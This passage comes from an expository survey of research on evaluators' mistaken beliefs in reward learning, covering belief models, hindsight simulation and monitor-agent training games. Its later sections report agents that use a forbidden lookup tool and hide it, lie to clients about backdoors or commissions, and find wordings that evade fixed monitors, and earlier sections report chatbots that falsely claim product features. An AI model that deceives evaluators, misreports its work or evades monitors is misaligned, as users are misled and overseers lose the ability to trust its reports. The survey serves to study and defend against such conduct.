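Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. By their Theorem 2.11, if the weights can take any values, a model is complete exactly when the real features of every trajectory are a linear combination of believed features. In the example, the messy program's real features are 1.2 times the tidy program's believed features minus 0.2 times its own believed features. The same combination of perceived returns, 1.2 × 13 − 0.2 × 8, gives the messy program's true return of 14.

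### Models that need not match the evaluator's concepts

This example assumes that the features the evaluator cares about are known. Lang and Forré relax that requirement with the idea of *covering*. A designer's belief model covers the evaluator's if, for any values the evaluator might have, a single set of weights in the designer's model reproduces both the true returns and the returns the evaluator perceives. The designer's model may use different features, and far more of them.

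A model that is both complete and covering leads to the correct return. The system looks for weights that reproduce the perceived returns, and covering guarantees that some such weights also give the correct true returns. The system might find other weights that fit, but in a complete model, all weights that produce the same perceived returns also produce the same true returns, so these are correct as well. Theorems 3.2 and 3.5 of the paper state what covering implies and how to establish it. Covering holds, for example, if a single linear translation turns the designer's features into the evaluator's, for both real and believed features.

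The two requirements conflict, because adding features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's concepts but harder to have a complete model. Suppose the designer adds tidiness as a third feature, because the evaluator might like tidy code for its own sake. The same feedback now has a second explanation, in which common inputs are worth 8, rare inputs nothing and tidiness 5. This explanation gives the same perceived returns as before, 13 and 8, but makes the tidy program the better one.

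More varied comparisons can decide between the two explanations. If the evaluator sees a tidy program crash on a rare input, the program's perceived return is 4 under the first explanation and 13 under the second. Knowledge about the evaluator's values can also narrow the range of weights. Lang and Forré give the example of a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, in which features and rewards have known symmetries. When two situations are interchangeable, judgements about one provide information about the other.

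Lang and Forré's practical proposal is to get the features from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data.

1. Use the network's internal activity, when it has full information about a trajectory, as the real features.
2. Adapt the network to mimic the evaluator's understanding of the same trajectory, and use its internal activity then as the believed features.
3. Find weights on the believed features that explain the evaluator's feedback.
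4. Apply those weights to the real features to obtain a reward for training.

The hope is that such a network represents enough concepts to include the evaluator's, so that nobody would need to list those concepts or put them into words. In terms of the SmartVault problem, the proposal deliberately simulates the human to interpret what people say, then applies their values to what the network itself represents.

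This requires that the same translation work for both sets of features, that the adapted network reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, and that the original network correctly represent what actually happened. Because the network has thousands of internal features, many different sets of weights may also fit a limited amount of feedback. Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and leave empirical tests to future work.

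Researchers could start with the programming task of Wen and colleagues, because its test suites show which programs are correct. They could ask evaluators how likely a program is to handle rare inputs, fit a belief model to the answers, and check whether the inferred reward tracks correctness better than approval does.

### Unknown beliefs and differences between people

The most serious objection is that the method requires the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody has recorded. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these beliefs can't be inferred from choices alone, so a belief model needs another source of evidence.

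Lang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two replies besides the robustness theorem. If the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how the environment works, designers only need to specify which policies the evaluator expected the agent to follow. This assumes an unusually good reasoner. For other evaluators, designers could train a model to predict their beliefs. This is more promising, since researchers can ask people what they think happened. But people may not be able to report every belief that influenced a judgement, and a long questionnaire would use up the time that RLHF is supposed to save.

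Beliefs also differ between people, and pooling their feedback can lead the system to infer the wrong return. The two evaluators in Example B have optimism 0.9 and 0.1. If $\beta = 1$ and a system pools their choices and assumes an optimism of 0.5, it infers from comparisons with a verbose success that a quiet success is worth about 6.5, and from comparisons with a failure that it is worth about 2.5, although the true value is 5. The estimates are off because the sigmoid is nonlinear, so averaging the choices is not equivalent to averaging the perceived returns.

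If the system models each person separately, their differences can help. Suppose one parent thinks it 75% likely that a clean floor means the dirt is gone, and the other thinks it 50% likely. Their perceived returns are 7 and 4, so

$$0.75a + 0.25b = 7, \qquad 0.5a + 0.5b = 4.$$

The only solution is $a = 10$ and $b = -2$. Together, the two parents remove an ambiguity that neither could remove alone.

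This requires the evaluators to have the same values. If the second parent has the same beliefs as the first but cares less about clean floors, the system will mistake a difference in values for a difference in beliefs. Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator with fixed values and suggest this may be reasonable when a written policy or constitution guides people's choices. Such a document makes shared values more plausible, though people may still interpret it differently.

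A wrong belief model can do harm that ordinary RLHF would not. If the programming evaluator really values tidiness and doesn't care about rare inputs, a system that attributes their choices to a mistaken belief will write messy programs they dislike. It will also treat their complaints as further evidence of the mistake. People who use this method let a belief model override the evaluator's stated preferences, so they need an independent way to check that model.

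Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on everything that happened with many cheap ones based on a partial view. In Example A, two kinds of fully informed comparison would be enough to infer true return if evaluators repeated them often enough to measure how frequently they chose each option. Comparing open with hidden success would show that the two are equally good. Comparing stopping with an open failure would determine the return of stopping, and the evaluators' known level of suspicion could then be used to calculate the return of a hidden failure.

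Another alternative is to let evaluators ask the AI system about what they could not see. This requires extracting a network's beliefs instead of modelling a person's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a limit on training a system to answer such questions honestly. The theorem concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*, meaning that the system's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will accept as true. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable system trained on such an evaluator's verdicts will give the answer the evaluator expects. The theorem does not apply if the evaluator always knows the correct answers to the training questions.

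## Evaluators who must predict outcomes, and feedback given afterwards

An evaluator can see everything an AI system did and still misjudge it, because the value of those actions may depend on what happens next. A shopper who asks a chatbot for advice reads the whole reply, but finds out whether the advice was good only after buying something. If the shopper rates the advice before then, the rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot's reply has influenced.

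### Why immediate feedback rewards raising hopes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with chatbots that advise shoppers. A purchase scores −1 if it lacks a feature the shopper needs, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true and buys that television.

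| Chatbot's reply | Shopper's decision | Utility the shopper expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Option A has 8K | Buys option A | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

With $\beta = 1$ in the choice formula, an evaluator who compares the replies before the purchase prefers the false one with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, about 69%. After the television arrives, the same evaluator prefers the honest one with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%.

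To express this in general, let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s, z)$ the utility the user will get on average by acting on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. Liang and colleagues define a *foresight value* and a *hindsight value*:

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s, z), \qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \sum_s P^W(s)\, U(s, z).$$

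Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world and $P^W$ is the belief of a separate *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user does or believes, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

The foresight value, like perceived return, is an average over beliefs. But the theory of Lang and colleagues doesn't cover an agent that talks its evaluator into a false belief, and the agent in the shopping case acts only by talking.

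### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice may harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model as the world model. It simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing the result. They call this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). The world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine the television's features, so a false claim can't improve the simulated television.

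The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. If the world model wrongly gives the television 8K resolution with probability $q$, the false claim has a hindsight value of $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, so honesty is still better whenever $q$ is below one half. Keeping the world model separate removes the reward for persuasion, but training will still favour recommending a product that the world model consistently overrates.

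Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. Let $D$ be the true difference in return between two courses of events, and suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An evaluator who sees $N$ steps of the outcome, and judges only those, prefers the first with a probability between $\sigma(\beta(D - e))$ and $\sigma(\beta(D + e))$, where

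$$e = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The proof sums the discounted differences between the two rewards over the later steps, which the evaluator hasn't seen. Each difference is at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ before discounting, so the discounted bounds form a geometric series with sum $e$.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $e$ is about 3.1 after the evaluator has seen 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e$ is still about 60 after 50 steps and takes about 756 steps to fall to 0.05. The theorem assumes that the evaluator ignores the remaining steps, so it doesn't cover an evaluator whom a chatbot has misled about them. But even very inaccurate guesses about those steps can add at most another $e$ to the error, provided the guesses stay within the possible range of rewards.

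### Tests with simulated and human shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all of these, but the user had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the user and the evaluator and was also the main world model. It compared 11,000 pairs of conversations for each task. In the main form of hindsight, the evaluator was told only whether the chosen item met the user's requirement.

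The following results are for a small model, Llama-2-7B, trained on the shopping task with a reward model. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, but its users would have been better off buying nothing. Direct preference optimisation gave the same pattern, with a true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight feedback. When the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the large model, the simulations were less accurate, but most of the improvement from hindsight feedback remained.

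All the training feedback came from a language model. As a check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the language model would agree with people in other scenarios.

They also recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots, this time based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item.

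| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely indicated which chatbot served people better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47). This is good evidence that people can't detect the false claims during the conversation, but weaker evidence about real purchases, because the requirements were assigned and the outcome came within minutes.

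In their 2026 paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference, Liang and colleagues also test whether the effect carries over to other tasks. Average accuracy on the parts of the TrustLLM trustworthiness benchmark that test for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

### Slow and hidden outcomes

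Hindsight corrects only the beliefs that the outcome contradicts. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentions only option A. The customer buys it and learns that it has adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper option was available. The customer's utility is 770/950, or about 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals all the information, which would expose the omission, but real customers seldom get that much information.

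People who don't buy anything also learn nothing from this kind of hindsight, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no option was suitable would keep its good rating.

Slow outcomes are difficult for a different reason. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later or depend on facts that emerge only then. A simulation can supply an outcome sooner, but somebody has to know how the advice would turn out. A list of features is enough to establish whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such list establishes the effect of career advice ten years later. If a world model has the same overly optimistic assumptions as the user, its simulation would confirm them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

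### Beliefs about what the agent can do

When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, they may also have to predict what it will do next. Suppose one clip shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a clumsy one may go over the edge after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people choose between such clips according to how capable they think the agent is.

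Its model uses the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ straight away. If the evaluator imagines that the agent will follow $\pi_b$, the probability that they prefer clip $h$ to clip $h'$ is

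$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\Big(\beta \Big[\sum_{h} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{h'} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

An earlier model by Knox and colleagues has the same form but assumes that the evaluator imagines a perfect agent.

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a decision where the agent gains 1 if it chooses well and loses 1 if it blunders. If the agent blunders with probability $q$, the risky action is worth $1 - 2q$. An evaluator who thinks $q$ is 10% values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it to the safe one. If $q$ is really 70%, the risky action is worth −0.4, and the evaluator's feedback has taught the agent to choose the worse action.

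The paper's error bound measures the evaluator's beliefs against an ideal, the beliefs that lead to the best policy training can produce from the available comparisons. If an evaluator's valuation of one action in one state is off by $\delta$, the trained policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is that best policy. The two policies differ only in the state where the evaluator is wrong. Each visit to it costs at most $\delta$, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed $1/(1 - \gamma)$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 5. That worst case requires the agent to spend all its time in the one state. If it spends 2% of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 0.1. When the evaluator is wrong about several states, these weighted losses add up.

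The bound assumes error-free choices and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state. In a neural network, a mistaken preference about one state can also change behaviour in others.

The researchers tested the effect of wrong beliefs by simulating an agent crossing a grid with cliffs and using a program as the evaluator. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the program assumed a rate that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

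| Rate assumed by the evaluator | Real rate 0 | Real rate 0.1 | Real rate 0.3 | Real rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Assuming a perfect agent was the best choice for two of the four agents, including the one that moved at random 10% of the time. For that agent, the correct belief gave less than half the return. The two clumsier agents did better under other assumptions, because assuming perfection led them to learn to walk too close to the cliffs. Even then, for an agent that moved at random half the time, assuming a rate of 0.1 was worse than assuming 0. The experiment therefore supports the paper's claim that assuming a perfect agent is often a mistake, but it also shows that more accurate beliefs don't always help.

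One study tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving in a simulator, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group.

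People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs of one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The group that watched no video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and nobody trained a car on the preferences, so it is unknown whether the video would have improved the result.

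The paper recommends showing evaluators typical, unfiltered behaviour from the current policy before they give feedback. It warns developers against selecting clips to push preferences in a chosen direction.

### Separating goals from beliefs about the world

The evaluator may know the agent's abilities but be wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, ask whether a learning system can still find out what the person wants. They compare three scores that people might use to choose between clips:

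- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards in the clip, $\sum r(s_t, a_t)$.
- **Cumulative advantage** is the sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip, $\sum A^*(s_t, a_t)$, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus the value the person expects from the last state onwards, $\sum r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$.

Their main example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Some people may think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. To add numbers, suppose there are seven squares in a row, the robot starts on square 2, reaching the treasure on square 7 gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A the robot moves one step left, to square 1. In clip B it moves two steps right, to square 4.

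| Score | A, if the person thinks the grid ends | B, if the person thinks the grid ends | A, if the person thinks it wraps | B, if the person thinks it wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Partial return favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. But someone who thinks the robot has just walked into a dead end is unlikely to prefer A. The other two scores favour B if the person thinks the grid ends and A if they think it wraps.

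Now suppose the grid really ends but the person thinks it wraps. A system that assumes cumulative advantage and knows the real grid infers from the preference for A that moving left is the best action. Only a large reward on the left would make that true, so the system learns a goal the person never had. A system that assumes partial return also tends to assign reward to the left edge, because the person keeps preferring clips that end there.

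A system that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the person's optimism about the left edge to $V$. It then discards $V$, keeps $r$, and uses its own knowledge of the grid to go right. It can separate $V$ from $r$ because $V$ counts only for the last square of a clip, while $r$ counts for every step. If two clips end on the same square, $V$ cancels and the person's choice between them depends only on the rewards.

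The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's results on whether a system with unlimited data can recover a person's goals. Where people choose by cumulative advantage, the system also has an accurate model of how the world works.

| How the person really chooses | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
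| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails if people with false beliefs choose by cumulative advantage. The false belief then affects the score of every action, not just that of the last state, so the system can't isolate it.

Their alignment theorem gives conditions under which bootstrapped return works. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences over whole futures. The person must also prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and they must imagine that the clip's influence on that future eventually fades. Some pair $(r, V)$ then reproduces all their choices between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair expresses their real goals, even if the futures they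 imagine are entirely wrong.

In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two artificial evaluators had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The system recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same place.

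A learned reward can go wrong even if the person's predictions are perfect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what happens when a system treats the value of a useful step as a reward. In its example, an agent waits in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth $M$, and returns to the neutral state. Suppose $M = 100$ and each attempt to leave the neutral state succeeds 1% of the time. Always moving on then gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. But if people like to see the agent getting close to the goal, the learned reward for the intermediate state might be 5 instead of −1. Under that learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove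 that standard reward learning can cause this when people choose by bootstrapped return and the system assumes partial return. They also cite an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key because its learned reward gave it credit for being there.

### Which false beliefs remain

These proposals deal with different mistakes, so a developer who adopts one may still be exposed to the others.

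| Proposal | False belief it deals with | False belief it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after a real or simulated outcome | How well a decision will turn out | Anything the outcome doesn't show or the simulation gets wrong |
| Showing evaluators how the agent behaves | How well the agent will carry on | How the world works, and what happened in the clip |
| Learning with bootstrapped return | What will follow the clip | What happened in the clip |

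Whether evaluators need to know the agent's abilities depends partly on how the agent learns. In the grid experiment with cliffs, the agent learned a policy directly from preferences, so its behaviour reflected the evaluator's overconfidence. A system that instead recovered the true reward function and then practised with its own clumsy movements could learn that walking near the cliff was too dangerous.

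Bootstrapped return and hindsight feedback could also complement each other. If every clip of a shopping chatbot ended before the purchase, nearly all the utility would come from the shopper's expectations, which a system using bootstrapped return discards. The system would need some clips that include the outcome, which hindsight simulation could supply.

None of the three corrects for an evaluator who misreads the clip. If someone thinks a hovering robot hand has grasped an object, bootstrapped return counts the imagined grasp as real reward. Correcting that mistake requires a better view or a model of what the evaluator believes they saw. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their approach with the theory of Lang and colleagues, but leave this to future work.

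## Agents whose evaluators see only part of the work

An AI agent may make dozens of tool calls, such as searches, file edits and purchases, then hand over a short report. People tend to judge the report or the final result because reading the full record takes too long. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that assistants already search the web and return only summaries. They also note that the original ChatGPT could process about 4,000 tokens at once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could process 2,000,000, roughly the length of 16 novels. They expect people to see less and less of what agents do.

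The agent also writes the report, so it influences what the evaluator sees. In Example A it did this with a single command option. In a free-form report it can leave out a step, misdescribe a source or give a false reason. Belief-aware training would need a model of what the evaluator believes after reading any report the agent might write.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the *monitor*, to read the whole record. They penalise the agent for any deception the monitor can prove.

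### A game between an agent and its monitor

Li and colleagues say that an agent gains a *deceptive advantage* when its perceived value $J_{\text{obs}}$ rises without a matching rise in true value. They measure this advantage as the difference in evaluation error, $\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is an honest policy with the highest true value. In the housework example, sweeping dirt under the couch has a deceptive advantage of 9 + 2.4 = 11.4 over honest cleaning.

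This measure is broader than deceptive inflation because it doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation. The child who carries the dirt past his parents misleads nobody, but he still has an advantage of 2.4 over one who cleans unseen.

The game has three steps.

1. The agent works on a task and produces a trajectory $\tau$. The evaluator sees only $o = O(\tau)$ and gives a reward $R_{\text{obs}}(o)$.
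2. The monitor sees both $\tau$ and $o$. It writes a critique $k$, which either describes a deception or reports that there is none.
3. A fixed *verifier* checks the critique and gives it a score $V(\tau, o, k)$.

The monitor's objective is to maximise its average score. The agent's objective is to maximise the average of $R_{\text{obs}}(o) - \lambda V(\tau, o, k)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A perfect verifier would give $+c$ for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and $-c$ for a false accusation or a missed deception.

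The solution of the game is an equilibrium in which the monitor gives the highest-scoring critique of every possible trajectory, including those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many trajectories and critiques, because choosing the best critique for each trajectory first leaves the agent with an ordinary decision problem.

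With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is honest if some honest policy $\pi^*$ has the highest true value and every dishonest policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\max_k V(\tau, O(\tau), k)\big] > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

The expected penalty must therefore exceed the deceptive advantage. If the child can only clean honestly or sweep the dirt under the couch, and $c = 1$, the condition requires $\lambda > 11.4$. But any penalty above 0.6 is enough, because sweeping looks only 0.6 better to the parents. The theorem requires more because its proof leaves out the true value that sweeping loses.

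The monitor is designed to detect deception, so the game does not address overjustification. For example, a child who carries the dirt past his parents to show he has cleaned is not penalised, so training would still favour this over cleaning unseen.

The verifier may also make mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which its expected score for any critique differs from the perfect score. Under perfect scoring, a correct critique scores at least $c$ higher than an incorrect one, and errors can shrink this difference by at most $2\varepsilon$. The critique with the highest expected score is therefore still correct if $\varepsilon < c/2$. For example, with $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a correct report of no deception scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6. The penalty must also remain large enough after allowing for the errors.

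### How the training works

Language models can write too many different critiques for anyone to compute the equilibrium exactly, so Li and colleagues approximate it by training the agent and the monitor in turn. In each round, the agent attempts every task in a batch five or eight times. The monitor criticises the attempts and trains on the verifier's scores for several updates while the agent stays fixed. The updated monitor then criticises the same attempts again, and the agent gets one update. This order gives the monitor time to adapt to the agent's latest behaviour before each agent update.

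An accusation contains an exact quotation of what the agent did, an exact quotation of the evidence against it, and one sentence explaining the problem. A program first checks that both quotations appear in the record. The verifier, the language model Qwen3-8B, then judges whether they support the accusation and gives a score from −1 to 1. Positive scores count against the agent, and negative scores are ignored because they would give it a bonus whenever the monitor made a false accusation.

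If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the monitor proves every deception and gives each a full score, any $\lambda$ above 1 leaves the agent worse off when it deceives. If the monitor proves only half of the deceptions, $\lambda$ may have to exceed 2.

Li and colleagues prove that this alternating training converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that each model's learning would settle at a single stable point wherever it started. They acknowledge that convergence in practice is still an open problem.

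### Tests with forbidden tools and hidden mistakes

Three tasks gave agents a reason to deceive.

- In a role-playing task, a private work log tells the agent that it wronged a client, for instance by leaving backdoors in a website's code. The client then asks why the site got hacked. A reward model scores the reply.
- In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using web search and has to state its source. It can also use an "Insider Lookup" that returns the correct answer, although the documentation forbids this. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.
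- In WebShop, the agent buys products to match a customer's request. Two tools that make this easier are reserved for human analysts, but the reward depends only on the purchase.

Li and colleagues compared their method with five others. One trained the agent on the task reward alone, and another mixed in general safety training. A third added a fixed monitor that gives only a verdict, and a fourth trained the agent to monitor its own reasoning. The fifth used the same critiques and verifier as the new method but never trained the monitor. The table gives the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). "Honest success" means completing the task without a forbidden tool.

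| Training | Deception in role-play | SearchQA: honest success | SearchQA: forbidden tool used | WebShop: honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed verdict monitor | 80.1% | 35.1% | 37.0% | 76.6% |
| Self-monitoring | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untrained critique monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
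| Trained critique monitor | 7.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 85.9% |

The trained monitor gave the best result in every column. Averaged over three agents, it beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 percentage points in role-play, 15.3 in SearchQA and 39.8 in WebShop. The WebShop gain varied widely between agents, from 64.1 points for Qwen3-4B to 5.4 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the reported margins of error are larger than the gain.

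The comparison with the untrained critique monitor is the most informative because only the monitor's training differs. Against a fixed monitor, deception often fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the agent keeps trying new wordings, and once one gets past the monitor, training reinforces it. In one role-play, an agent that had taken secret commissions told its client that it recommended expensive brands for their quality. In another, the agent admitted introducing backdoors but said it had done so inadvertently.

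### Using a forbidden tool and hiding it

Li and colleagues also measured directly how often agents misreport their work in SearchQA, by counting the episodes in which an agent used the forbidden lookup but presented its answer as the result of ordinary search.

| Agent | Task reward only | Fixed verdict monitor | Untrained critique monitor | Trained critique monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.6% | 0.1% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
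| Qwen3-4B | 7.4% | 24.0% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Agents trained on the task reward alone used the lookup almost every time but usually disclosed it. The reward did not depend on the source statement, so training gave them little incentive to conceal the lookup. For Qwen3-4B, adding the untrained critique monitor barely reduced use of the lookup, from 99.9% to 97.3% of episodes, but increased concealment more than sixfold. A monitor that an agent can evade may therefore leave people with less accurate reports than no monitor.

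Li and colleagues attribute the deception in all three tasks to the evaluator's limited view. This fits SearchQA and WebShop, where the reward did not depend on how the agent reached its result. But the reward in those tasks was a fixed scoring rule, so it resembles a proxy that omits an attribute more than a person who guesses what the agent did.

The explanation is weaker in role-play, because the reward model had access to everything, including the private log and the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that it could still miss a subtle omission, but that would be a failure of understanding rather than a lack of information. Training on the task reward also did not always increase deception in role-play. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced the deception rate from 69.0% to 30.9%.

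### What the monitor can't catch

The method requires a monitor that can read a complete record of what the agent did. The monitor's full view then replaces the evaluator's limited one, but the method does not protect against effects that nobody recorded.

The monitor's instructions also tell it not to report wrong answers, weak reasoning or failed tasks unless they involve dishonesty. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed the full test suites, might therefore receive no penalty. In SearchQA and WebShop, by contrast, the documentation states the rule and the record contains the forbidden tool call, so the monitor only has to quote both.

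The verifier may also be unreliable. Without the check on quotations, it approved about half of the bad critiques, and the agent used the forbidden lookup in nearly every episode. With the full design and Gemma-3-4B, the measured error was 0.485 of $c$, just under the limit of 0.5. This figure is twice the rate at which the verifier wrongly rejected valid critiques. It is an average over many cases, but the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit for every trajectory and critique. A verifier that is right most of the time could still make errors in particular cases that the agent learns to exploit.

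A smaller monitor with 3 billion parameters also supervised the Qwen3-8B agent about as well as the full-sized monitor did, with a deception rate of 5.6% in role-play. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that weak monitors could supervise stronger agents. But the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, as capable as the agent, and all the agents were small by current standards.

### When hiding something helps the user

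A monitor of this kind treats misleading concealment as misconduct. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would sometimes restrict what the human sees. They study *assistance games*, in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows exactly what it depends on.

An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that someone could reconstruct the less informative observation from the more informative one alone, but not the reverse.

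In the main example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install. Some versions won't work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. A working installation earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

Suppose the list has six versions, of which two are compatible. A user who sees the full list and picks at random succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the user always succeeds, even without knowing that the list was filtered. Removing them counts as interference, because the shorter list can be made by crossing four lines off the full one, but it is the best thing the assistant can do.

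If the user does know about it, the shorter list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list does not. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what the human can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference in this second sense.

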